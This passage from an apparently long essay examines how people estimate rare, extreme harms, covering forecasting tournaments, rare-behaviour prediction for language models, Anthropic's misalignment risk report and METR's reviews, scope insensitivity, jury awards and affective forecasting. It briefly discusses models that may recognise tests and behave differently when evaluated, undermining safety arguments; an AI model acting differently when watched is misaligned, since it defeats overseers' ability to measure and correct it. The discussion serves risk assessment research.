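The experts may have done better on AI only because they expected faster change in general, so their success there doesn't show that they are more likely to be right about extinction. They also expected faster change in climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32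 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

Participants' accuracy on these short-run questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy offers limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe. With 38 questions and such small differences in skill, a modest link could easily have gone undetected. Still, these results don't identify a more accurate group of forecasters whose long-run estimates could settle the dispute.

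Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen. A formula that always predicts no change does well on questions about unlikely events until one of those events happens, and then it is completely wrong. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

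### Why feedback fails in the tail

Waiting for events cannot show, within a useful time, who is right about very small probabilities. Suppose forecasters answer a series of questions about whether a disaster will happen, and the true chance is 0.1% for each question. One forecaster always says 0.1% and another always says 1%. How many questions would it take for the evidence to favour the accurate forecaster by 20 to 1?

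Each time the disaster fails to happen, the odds in favour of the accurate forecaster grow by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each time it does happen, they shrink by a factor of ten, because the rival gave it ten times the probability. If *p* is the true chance and *q* is the rival's forecast, the average gain per question, measured in logarithms, is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

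With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01 this comes to 0.0067. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0, so the accurate forecaster needs about 450 questions on average. The table gives the result for other forecasts that are ten times too high.

| True chance (and accurate forecast) | Rival forecast | Independent questions needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 6 |
| 1% | 10% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 450 |
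| 0.01% | 0.1% | 4,500 |

Luck makes this worse, because a single disaster early in the series cancels the evidence from about 250 questions on which no disaster happened. The worse forecaster then looks better for a long time.

The tournament produced 38 answers in about three years. At that pace, 450 would take some 35 years, even if every question concerned a one-in-a-thousand event. The questions would also have to be independent, and questions about disasters seldom are, since ten questions about nuclear weapons in different countries may all depend on whether the same war happens. Distinguishing the superforecasters' 0.38% from the experts' 3% would take about 160 independent cases if the superforecasters are right and about 80 if the experts are, but the twenty-first century is only one case.

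Brier scores add to the difficulty because they barely penalise errors in tiny probabilities. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that the scores put too much emphasis on questions about fairly common events. A forecaster who says 60% for a fair coin scores 0.02 points worse on average than one who says 50%. A forecaster who says 1% for a one-in-a-thousand disaster is wrong by a factor of ten, but scores only 0.00016 points worse on average than one who says 0.1%. Paleka and colleagues also point out that questions written from news reports favour events that happened, since newspapers rarely report that nothing occurred. A forecaster who exaggerates rare events would look better on such questions than on a fair selection.

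Some of the tournament's next results will be more informative than others. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1, so the superforecasters would need many such results to build an equally strong case.

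### Taleb against Tetlock

Nassim Taleb thinks forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for extreme events. In a 2022 article, he and his co-writers called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that used sports-like contests to estimate extreme risks. They said it should have used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for the largest values in a data set. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the programme never aimed to estimate extreme risks. US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that events would soon settle, so the organisers chose questions they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of being answered yes. On more than 400 of these, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% better than those of its competitors and control groups.

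In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They add that nobody had tested how well their selection and training prepare people for extreme risks, so neither side knows how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

Their own illustration shows how the same skill can become less useful when events are rare. To catch half of the real events, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 16% of the cases where nothing happens, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. If half of all cases are real, 76% of the superforecasters' alarms are correct, compared with 62% of the ordinary forecasters'. If only one case in 1,000 is real, about one in 320 of the superforecasters' alarms is correct, compared with one in 620 of the ordinary forecasters'. The superforecasters still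 raise about half as many false alarms, but more than 99% of the alarms they raise are false.

Taleb would accept many false alarms to avoid ruin. Tetlock and colleagues object that acting on every alarm would be expensive and would let anyone with a frightening enough story veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders. Taleb accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, so he too has to judge how likely such claims are to be true. Tetlock and colleagues seem to be right that people need these judgments, but that doesn't show that people can make them well.

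For some risks, extreme value theory can replace much of the human judgment in these estimates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how to predict how often an AI model will do something that never appeared in testing. Researchers measure the probability that the model will produce a given output for each of several hundred test prompts. Even if every probability is low, the highest ones follow a pattern that researchers can extend to predict what will happen over many more prompts. The method's average error was about 0.8 on a logarithmic scale. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) had errors of 3.3 to 4.0.

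This works because a model can answer thousands of prompts, and it should keep working as long as later prompts resemble the tested ones. It helps much less with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, or with a disaster that depends on how governments respond, so people still have to judge those cases.

### A current case: Anthropic's risk report

AI companies now publish such judgments about their own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades its main claims in words. One claim is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout their behaviour. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Each of the four lines of argument for this claim supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

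How strong four moderate arguments are together depends on how independent they are. Suppose someone starts by putting the chance of a disaster at 30%, and each argument alone would cut the odds to a third. Four independent arguments bring the chance down to about 0.5%. If all four rest on the same evidence, they bring it down only to 12.5%, the same as one argument alone. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could weaken several of the arguments at once.

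Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the best guess was a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they had relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

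Anthropic and its reviewers agreed on the verdict but disagreed about the reasons for it, which matters for the next model. If good training keeps the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, but if only the models' limited ability does, every improvement removes some of the protection. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. They would probably have reached the same verdict if the risk were higher, so their review is weak evidence that it is low.

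A short record without disasters is weak evidence that they are unlikely. In an earlier review of the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, partly because weeks of use had brought no major incident. Weeks of use can reveal frequent misbehavior, but if a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each week, four weeks would still pass without one 96% of the time.

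METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which drew on extensive unpublished data. The review again found that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Early warnings are easier to argue about than catastrophes because they concern things people can observe now.

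Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there is a more basic problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists don't have to trust the investigators' judgment. Although this would not produce the hundreds of outcomes that scoring requires, it would let more people check the reasons behind an estimate, which were the subject of the disagreement in the October review.

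### A test that could decide

None of these results shows whether people estimate probabilities badly because an event is rare, because it is terrible, or because they have had no practice, and all three apply to extinction. A better test would use rare events whose true frequency researchers can measure without waiting for a disaster, such as rare behaviors of AI models.

Forecasters could read a description of a model and a hundred of its answers, then estimate how often it will behave in a particular way. Researchers would run the model millions of times and count how often it does. Ten million runs would yield about a hundred instances of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000, enough to measure its frequency fairly well. The researchers would choose behaviours that occur once in ten answers, once in a thousand and once in 100,000. At each frequency they would pair a harmless behaviour,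 such as using an odd word, with a dangerous one, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. Some forecasters would first practise on other behaviours and get immediate feedback on their estimates. The researchers could also vary the "1 in X" format and the list of examples separately, which the public survey did not do.

Kahneman and Klein's account would be right about this task if errors grew with rarity by the same amount for harmless and dangerous behaviours, and practice removed most of those errors. If people misjudged dangerous behaviours more than equally rare harmless ones, even after practice, the harm itself would be distorting their estimates.

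## Judging how much worse a larger harm is

To compare two risks, people have to judge how likely each harm is and how much worse the larger one would be.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The survey about drowning birds that Yudkowsky cites came out of research funded by Exxon. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, the company expected governments to put a price on the damage by asking the public what nature was worth to them, so it paid for research into whether such surveys measure anything accurately. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues questioned 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. The researchers told respondents that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil and that a new rule could make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting. They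 then asked for the most the respondent's household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to prevent about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths, depending on the group.

The average answers were the $80, $78 and $88 that Yudkowsky reports, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The average payment per bird therefore fell from 4 cents to 0.044 cents, by a factor of about 90.

One way to measure sensitivity to scale is to suppose that the value people place on preventing a harm of size *N* follows a power rule:

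value = *a* × *N*<sup>*b*</sup>

If *b* is 1, people value preventing a harm ten times as large ten times as much, and if it is 0, size makes no difference. Comparing the smallest and largest bird groups gives *b* = ln(88/80) / ln(100), or about 0.02. Individual answers varied so much that the real difference between those two groups could plausibly have been $37 instead of $8, but *b* would still be only about 0.08.

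Exxon stood to pay less if courts distrusted these surveys, which is a reason for caution. But William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test. A companion survey similarly found that people would pay no more to limit the damage from all oil spills than from small spills alone, even though the larger programme included the smaller one.

Critics can also point to the questionnaire. It described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of 8.5 million birds, so all three numbers would have seemed small to anyone who thought about the whole population. In early trials, people also tended to guess what the policy would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them. The netting costs the same however many birds it saves, so if some people in the final survey were still guessing the cost, they had no reason to give a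 higher figure when more birds would be saved.

Kevin Boyle, who worked on the study, raised another objection in a foreword to its 2010 edition. Shoppers can compare the things they might buy, but each person in the experiment saw only one number of birds. Defenders of valuation surveys say that well-designed ones often show sensitivity to scale, and Boyle cites an experiment in which people who could compare several levels showed more of it. However, a survey passes the usual test if people will reliably pay more to prevent a larger harm. With enough respondents, a *b* of 0.1 would pass, even though people would value preventing a hundredfold larger harm only 1.6 times as highly.

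No one should expect a *b* of 1 here. Proportional answers would have required the average household in the largest group to offer $8,000 a year. Someone who cares more about the survival of the species than about each bird could also reasonably see little difference between losing 0.02% of the population and losing 2%, and so value each bird less as the number of deaths rises. A falling value per human life is harder to defend, since the millionth person to die loses as much as the first.

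### Numbing to large numbers

Paul Slovic and his colleagues argued that people value each life less as the numbers grow. They started from the finding that people notice a small change in a weak stimulus more easily than the same change in a strong one. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) reported a similar pattern for lives, which the researchers called psychophysical numbing. People preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. In another of the researchers' studies, people said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding. They set a much higher minimum when the disease threatened more people.

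Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the original studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain and got mixed results. Both replications of the second study found numbing. All three replications of the first found the opposite, a preference for saving the smaller proportion of lives, and in one of them the reversed effect was larger than the original. If people had a settled view that lives count for less in a large disaster, the effect should not reverse when researchers repeat the study. Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including whether people judge the options together or separately and whether they put their own country first.

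These failures are evidence against numbing as a general law, but they don't refute the bird results, because the studies tested different things. The replicated studies varied the number of lives at risk and kept the number saved constant, whereas the bird survey varied the number saved.

In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic also argues that statistics of genocide, however large, don't stir emotion and so don't move people to act. He concludes that the world needs moral argument and international law as well as moral feeling. This is mainly a claim about motivation. A person could feel no more about 800,000 deaths than about 8,000 and still correctly report that there were a hundred times as many. So whether raters make this kind of mistake may depend on whether they report a feeling or work out an answer.

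### Shared outrage and erratic awards

People have most trouble when they must turn a moral judgment into a number on a scale with no upper limit. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports an experiment on punitive damages, the money that a US court can make a wrongdoer pay on top of compensating the victim. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), by the same researchers, describes the experiment for non-specialists.

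They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each person read ten short cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury and had already won $200,000 in compensation. The cases came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the company and sometimes the severity of the injury. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely to punish it, both from 0 to 6. A third group set the punishment in dollars.

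The researchers then simulated juries. For each version, they drew twelve people's answers at random and took the median as the verdict, then repeated this with new draws. If juries are predictable, two independent sets of verdicts should correlate strongly. The correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. Even with thirty people on each jury, the correlation for dollars rose only to 0.80.

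Men and women, rich and poor, and black, white and Hispanic respondents ranked the cases in almost the same order by how much punishment they deserved, though women were somewhat more severe. But in the case that people most wanted to punish, the middle 95% of awards from simulated juries ranged from $500,000 to $15 million.

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the difference to what psychologists call scaling without a modulus. A modulus is a reference point, such as an instruction to call one particular noise 5 and rate other noises against it. Without one, people choose their own units. One person might rate a noise 200 and another might rate it 10. If the first person rates a louder noise 500, the second will probably rate it 25. They agree that the louder noise is two and a half times as loud as the other, although their numbers differ by a factor of 20.

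The same thing happens with awards. Suppose every juror perceives the same severity *s*, but each has a personal unit *u*:

award = *u* × *s*, so log(award) = log *u* + log *s*

Jurors who agree completely about *s* will still disagree about the award if their units differ. A juror has little idea what $1 million would mean to a company, and nothing in the case provides a unit. Because awards cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, a few jurors with large units can also make the top of the range much higher.

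Real verdicts offer some support for this account. Sunstein and colleagues mention research that found the logarithms of actual punitive awards fairly predictable. They accept the finding but reply that defendants have to pay in dollars, not log dollars.

The researchers also used a formula to convert the simulated juries' punishment ratings into dollars. The converted ratings came closer than the dollar juries did to the median award of everyone who had judged the case. In the typical case, the dollar juries' error was more than twice as large. The researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same people, so it might do less well elsewhere. The formula improves agreement with the wider public, which would make awards more accurate only if the public's median were the right award.

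Yudkowsky thinks some predictions about AI have the same weakness. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he suggests that people asked when advanced AI will arrive often pick a number, perhaps 50 or 500, to express how hard the problem feels, and then add the word "years".

Exxon funded the jury research too. The participants read brief summaries, heard no lawyers and did not deliberate. Sunstein (2024) reports in *The outrage heuristic* that discussion raised dollar awards in a later experiment. But the contrast between ratings and dollars doesn't depend on how realistic the study was, since all three groups read the same summaries.

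### What a bounded scale hides

A scale from 0 to 6 removes much of the disagreement about units, but, like Anthropic's harm scale, it has a ceiling. The jury experiment hardly tested the ceiling, because every case had a single plaintiff.

A rating scale can compress differences in severity even below its maximum. Two of the cases against large companies had average punishment ratings of 5.14 and 4.95, while the typical awards were $2 million and $560,000. The dollar figures are noisy, so the jurors may not have thought the first case was about three and a half times as serious as the second. If they did, their ratings showed that as a difference of only about a fifth of a point.

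People also agreed about how outrageous a company's behaviour was, but their outrage did not change when the researchers made the injury worse and left the behaviour the same. Punishment ratings rose slightly, and the average award rose from about $730,000 to $1.17 million. It makes sense to blame two equally reckless companies equally, even if one happened to cause less harm. But a safety team that asks how outrageous an AI agent's action was may get consistent answers and still learn little about how much damage it did.

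A rating can also depend on what else the rater has seen. People who judged a case on its own tended to place it near the middle of the scale. When they had other cases to compare, they rated serious cases as more serious and mild ones as milder. A reviewer who sees a grave incident on its own might therefore underrate it.

Economists generally treat the steps on a rating scale as equal, an assumption that *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) tests. Suppose that raters of AI incidents instead use each extra point to mean ten times as much harm. An action with an even chance of a 2 or a 10 has an average score of 6, but its average harm is about half that of a 10, or a score of about 9.7. Averaging the scores would therefore make an even chance of disaster look like a moderate incident.

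### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how much worse it would be for everyone to die than for nearly everyone to die. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. He thought the second difference was bigger, and many philosophers who share his view argue that only extinction would deprive humanity of its whole future.

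Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction with catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of people. They asked those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The table shows how many chose the second, and so thought extinction uniquely bad.

| What participants read | British public | US public | Oxford students |
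|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| A promise that the long future would be far better than today | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The step from no catastrophe to 80% killed involves four times as many deaths as the step from 80% to 100%, so someone who cares only about the people killed should judge the first step to be greater. The usual answer in the first row is therefore not scope insensitivity. The question is whether people had considered the future and decided that it mattered less, or had not thought about it.

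The reminder told people little that they could not have worked out for themselves, yet it doubled the share in both countries where the researchers tried it. This suggests that many had not considered the point until they were reminded. The promise of a far better future is different because it adds a new fact, and it is reasonable to think that losing a better future is worse. People may also guess from a prompt which answer the researchers want, so some of the change may be politeness.

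Half of the British participants who read the reminder did not find extinction uniquely bad. Some may believe, after reflection, that people who are never born lose nothing. In a separate American survey, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was close to the midpoint of the scale. Philosophers disagree about this, so such answers are not necessarily errors.

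More recent experiments suggest that people can change their numerical answers without changing their priorities. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among participants who had first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million, apparently because the comparison made the size of extinction clearer. Yet when participants weighed extinction against healthcare, education and three other issues, the two groups' priorities were almost the same. Teaching people to multiply the probability of a loss by its size did not change their priorities either.

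The percentages may have been loose expressions of concern, like the jurors' dollar amounts, or people may base their priorities on something other than expected losses, such as a duty to those who already need help. How the question is asked also matters. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but when people in another survey ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average.

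### Telling an error from a considered view

A low value per bird or per life doesn't show whether someone has made a mistake, but inconsistent answers can. On average, people in the bird survey would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. If that is their considered view, the last 198,000 birds are worth only $8 to them. Researchers could tell a new group that they already pay $80 a year for a programme that protects 2,000 birds, then ask how much more they would pay to protect the other 198,000. An average near $8 would support the considered view. An average near $80 would mean that people were paying for the idea of saving birds, whatever the number, and would pay about $160 in total for two parts of a programme they valued at $88 as a whole.

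The same test would work for human deaths, with ratings of badness in place of payments. One group would rate a disaster that kills a million people. Another would learn that a million people have already died and rate how much worse a second million deaths would be. Both groups would rate the deaths against the same reference case, so that differences in how people use the scale did not hide the result. The researchers would then show each person what their answers imply about the value of a life and let them revise those answers.

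If people rated the second million deaths as much less bad than the first, and still did so after seeing what that implied, it would be their considered view that additional deaths matter less. But if they rated the first and second million about equally, and a third group rated two million deaths together as hardly worse than one million, the low rating for the larger disaster would be an error by their own standards.

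## Predicting how intense experiences will feel

How bad a harm is also depends on how strongly each victim suffers and for how long. Most people who rate severe harms have never lived through them, so they have to imagine the feelings. Psychologists call predicting feelings *affective forecasting*, though they have mostly studied people's predictions about themselves. According to Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2003), people usually know whether an event will feel good or bad, especially if they have been through something similar. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Most often they overestimate both, which Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias.

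### Breakups, tenure and coping

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked students at the University of Texas to rate their general happiness from 1 to 7. Students who had never been through a breakup averaged 5.3 and expected to be at 3.9 two months after one. Students whose relationships had ended within the past two months averaged 5.4. Predictions about falling in love were much more accurate. Single students expected to be at 5.8 six months into a relationship, and students in relationships averaged between 5.7 and 5.9.

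Some of the students who had been through a breakup had presumably wanted it, so the researchers next studied an event that hardly anyone wants, being denied tenure. Assistant professors expected to average 3.4 over the first five years after a denial. Former colleagues who had been denied tenure within the past five years averaged 4.7, but there were only seven of them. Both studies also compared one group's forecasts with another group's feelings, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

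Gilbert and colleagues list six possible reasons for the error, and later research has concentrated on two. One is that people think about the event and forget what else will happen. A mother who imagines life seven years after the death of a child is unlikely to think about her other child's school play. When researchers had American college football fans write down how they would spend the days after a big game, the fans still overestimated the game's effect on their happiness, but by less.

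The other reason is that people overlook their own ability to cope. They find excuses for a failure or decide that they never much liked the partner who left. Coping this way works best when people don't notice themselves doing it, so they don't expect it. Overlooking it would also explain why the students misjudged breakups but not new relationships, since people don't need to cope with good news.

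### Why a milder harm can last longer

If strong distress triggers coping and mild distress does not, a mild harm could bother someone for longer than a severe one. Gilbert and other colleagues tested this in *The Peculiar Longevity of Things Not So Bad* (2004). Participants expected their dislike of a person to last longer if that person had hurt them a lot rather than a little, but it lasted longer when the hurt was small.

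An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a severe harm causes 8 units of distress in the first week, and coping then halves the distress every week. A mild harm causes 4 units, which is too little to trigger coping, so the distress fades by only 10% a week. After three weeks, the severe harm causes 1 unit a week and the mild one 2.9. Over all weeks, the severe harm causes 16 units and the mild one 40, so a person who judged both by the first week would wrongly expect the severe harm to cause more distress in total.

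The study measured dislike of the offender, though, and a victim can stop resenting someone and still suffer. It also found that people's dislike lasted longer when the offender had badly hurt someone else than when the offender had badly hurt them. People who rate AI incidents are usually bystanders, so their anger may be a poor guide to how the victims feel.

Coping may matter for irreversible harms too. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) found that people do not foresee that they will be happier with outcomes they cannot change. *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by the wellbeing research group Happier Lives Institute, describes patients who had an ostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel through the abdomen. Those whose ostomy was reversible were less satisfied with their lives than those whose ostomy was permanent. Permanence does not always make the victim feel worse, but it still raises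 the stakes because nobody can correct the mistake.

### What people think the question means

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that much of the apparent error arises because participants misunderstand the question. In the usual experiment, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time later. When that time comes, they report their general happiness, and nobody mentions the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to mean how they will feel when they think about the event.

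Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, researchers asked students how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. After his victory, some students rated their happiness in general and others rated their happiness about the result. Predictions correlated at 0.30 with general happiness and at 0.89 with happiness about the result. When the researchers asked other students how they had understood the general question, at least three-quarters said they thought it was about the election.

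The 0.89 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it pools supporters of Obama with supporters of his opponent, John McCain. Anyone who knows which candidate they prefer can predict much of the difference between the two groups' feelings. In a similar study of exam grades, the correlation for feelings about the grade was only 0.31. But the average forecast in that study was accurate. Among students who did worse than they had hoped, adding two questions to clarify the general one reduced the average error from 1.94 points to 0.63 on a nine-point scale.

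Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies. People overestimated how intense their general mood would be some time after an event by 0.80 standard deviations. They overestimated how intense their feelings about the event itself would be by 0.37 standard deviations after a delay, but did not overestimate them immediately after the event.

Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others and mixed conditions designed to produce opposite effects. They recalculated the 0.37 as 0.53, and the figure for immediate feelings as between 0.35 and 0.50 instead of about zero. These errors are substantial but still smaller than 0.80.

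The reply, Levine, Lench and colleagues' *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), includes a new experiment in which people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad the whole article would make them feel. Their forecasts averaged 4.9 on a nine-point scale. People who rated their feelings straight after reading the article averaged 4.3. Those who first answered two questions about how well it was written and whether it held their attention averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9. Levine and colleagues report that the forecasts did not differ significantly from the immediate ratings, but the difference would have been significant without a correction for comparing several groups. The forecasts were probably a little too high for the first moments and far too high for a few minutes later.

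Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling (2012) questioned how earlier studies measured accuracy. If three people predict happiness of 2, 3 and 4 and then feel 5, 6 and 7, each is wrong by three points, but their predictions correctly rank who will be happiest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* reports that they reanalysed the studies' raw data and judged people's predictions more favourably than the original researchers had. But the average correlation between prediction and feeling was only 0.28 over 16 studies, so predictions accounted for about 8% of the differences between people. The correlation also reflects how well predictions rank people who face the same event, whereas a rater usually has to rank events. Someone who knows that they take bad news harder than their friends may still not know whether blindness is worse than chronic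 pain.

Later work has narrowed the dispute by separating kinds of feeling. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, studied 643 students who were awaiting exam grades and 706 Americans around the 2016 election. People predicted how strongly they would feel about the event more accurately than how often they would have those feelings or how the event would affect their mood. The error about mood grew as time passed.

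A diary study described by Levine and colleagues found a similar split after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months later, people's everyday emotions were the same as before the attacks, but they felt intense fear, sadness and anger about the attacks. Doré and colleagues (2016) asked people to predict such feelings several years ahead, and Lench and colleagues cite the results as evidence that people can predict how strong the feelings will be.

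Few studies involve harms as grave as those that matter most in AI oversight. Researchers often study elections, most recently in *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026), because the date is known and many people care about the result, but few voters suffer harm that serious.

### Remembered pain and imagined craving

Even people who have been through something painful have to judge it from memory. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman studied patients who had just had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. According to the Happier Lives Institute, patients judged the total pain by its worst moment and its last few minutes, and the length of the procedure made little difference.

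If remembered pain were the average of the peak and the end, a ten-minute procedure that peaks at 8 and ends at 7 would be remembered as a 7.5. Adding ten minutes in which the pain slowly falls to 2 would lower the remembered pain to 5, even though the patient would have suffered everything in the shorter procedure and more. A rater who relied on such memories would underrate long suffering, especially if it eased toward the end.

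Part of this may again come from the question, since people who are asked how painful something was may reasonably give an average rather than a total. Levine and colleagues cite experiments by Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein in which people paid more attention to duration when the context made clear that it mattered.

Loewenstein is better known for finding that people in a calm state misjudge how they will feel in an aroused one, usually by underestimating the feeling. In examples from Wilson and Gilbert (2005), shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and heroin users who have just injected underestimate how badly they will crave the drug. A rater at a desk is in a similar position when judging a scenario about torture or starvation.

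### Illness and states worse than death

Health economists have to put numbers on suffering to decide which treatments to fund, and they often get those numbers by asking people who have never had the illness. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study in which healthy people expected their mood to average −0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2 if they needed dialysis for kidney failure. Dialysis patients' mood averaged 0.7, almost the same as the 0.8 of healthy people.

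The institute concludes that researchers should ask the patients. That seems right for questions about mood, but patients' answers also have problems. The sickest may be unable to reply, and the rest may use the scale differently after years of illness. Kidney transplant recipients remembered their lives before the operation as worse than they had rated them at the time. Dialysis patients also thought they would be much happier if they were healthy, rating that imagined mood at 1.2, so they did not regard the illness as harmless.

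Valuations spread most widely for conditions that people consider worse than death, and part of the spread comes from arithmetic. In one common method, full health counts as 1 and being dead as 0. If a person thinks ten years with an illness are worth the same as seven healthy years, the illness has a value of 0.7. For a state worse than death, the interviewer looks for a mixture of *t* years in that state and 10 − *t* healthy years that the person finds no better and no worse than dying now. The value *v* of the state then follows from

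*t* × *v* + (10 − *t*) = 0, so *v* = −(10 − *t*) / *t*

| Years in the bad state | Healthy years needed to make up for them | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | −4 |
| 1 | 9 | −9 |
| 0.25 | 9.75 | −39 |

The last two answers differ by nine months, but their values differ by 30, which is thirty times the distance between death and full health. For an illness better than death, a nine-month difference changes the value by only 0.075. So valuations of the worst states would vary enormously even if people's answers were no noisier than usual. Economists often prevent this by setting a minimum value of −1, but then extreme agony can get the same value as a state only somewhat worse than death.

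### Whether intensity itself makes the error grow

Regression to the mean alone would make extreme forecasts look worst, as it does with severity ratings. If forecasts and feelings have the same average and vary equally, the forecasts are right on average. But with a correlation of 0.28, a forecast one standard deviation above average is typically too high by 0.72 standard deviations, and a forecast two above is typically too high by 1.44.

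Regression could even contribute to the average error across studies. Psychologists choose to study events such as breakups because they expect them to hurt, and events that people expect to be very upsetting tend to be less upsetting than expected. *Regressive Judgment* adds that biases arise when regression is stronger for some things than for others. It should be stronger for experiences that people know little about. Forecasts of extreme suffering would then be less accurate because the suffering is unfamiliar, regardless of how intense it is.

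Regression doesn't explain the study of grudges as easily, because it can shrink the difference between a severe harm and a mild one but can't reverse their order. The study is the best evidence that the error grows with severity, but it concerns dislike, and experimenters can't ethically hurt people very badly.

People overestimate how long they will be unhappy because they get distracted and they cope. Someone in agony can do neither, so that result should not be extended to the worst suffering. The Happier Lives Institute cites evidence that people with chronic pain are less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments, perhaps because pain keeps drawing their attention. Together with the findings on craving, this suggests that people overestimate the lasting misery of a single dramatic loss and underestimate suffering that does not let up. No study has measured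 this error across experiences from mild to extreme, so whether it grows steadily with intensity is unknown.

A rater can therefore even rank two harms in the wrong order. In another study in the institute's review, people expected others to adapt to depression better than to paraplegia, although the reverse is more likely. If one AI system's mistake leaves a user paralysed and another's leaves a user depressed for years, most raters might wrongly agree that the first user will be unhappier. Their choice could still be defensible if they were judging the loss of abilities rather than mood. This research also doesn't help raters assess a painless death, which leaves no later feelings to compare with a forecast.

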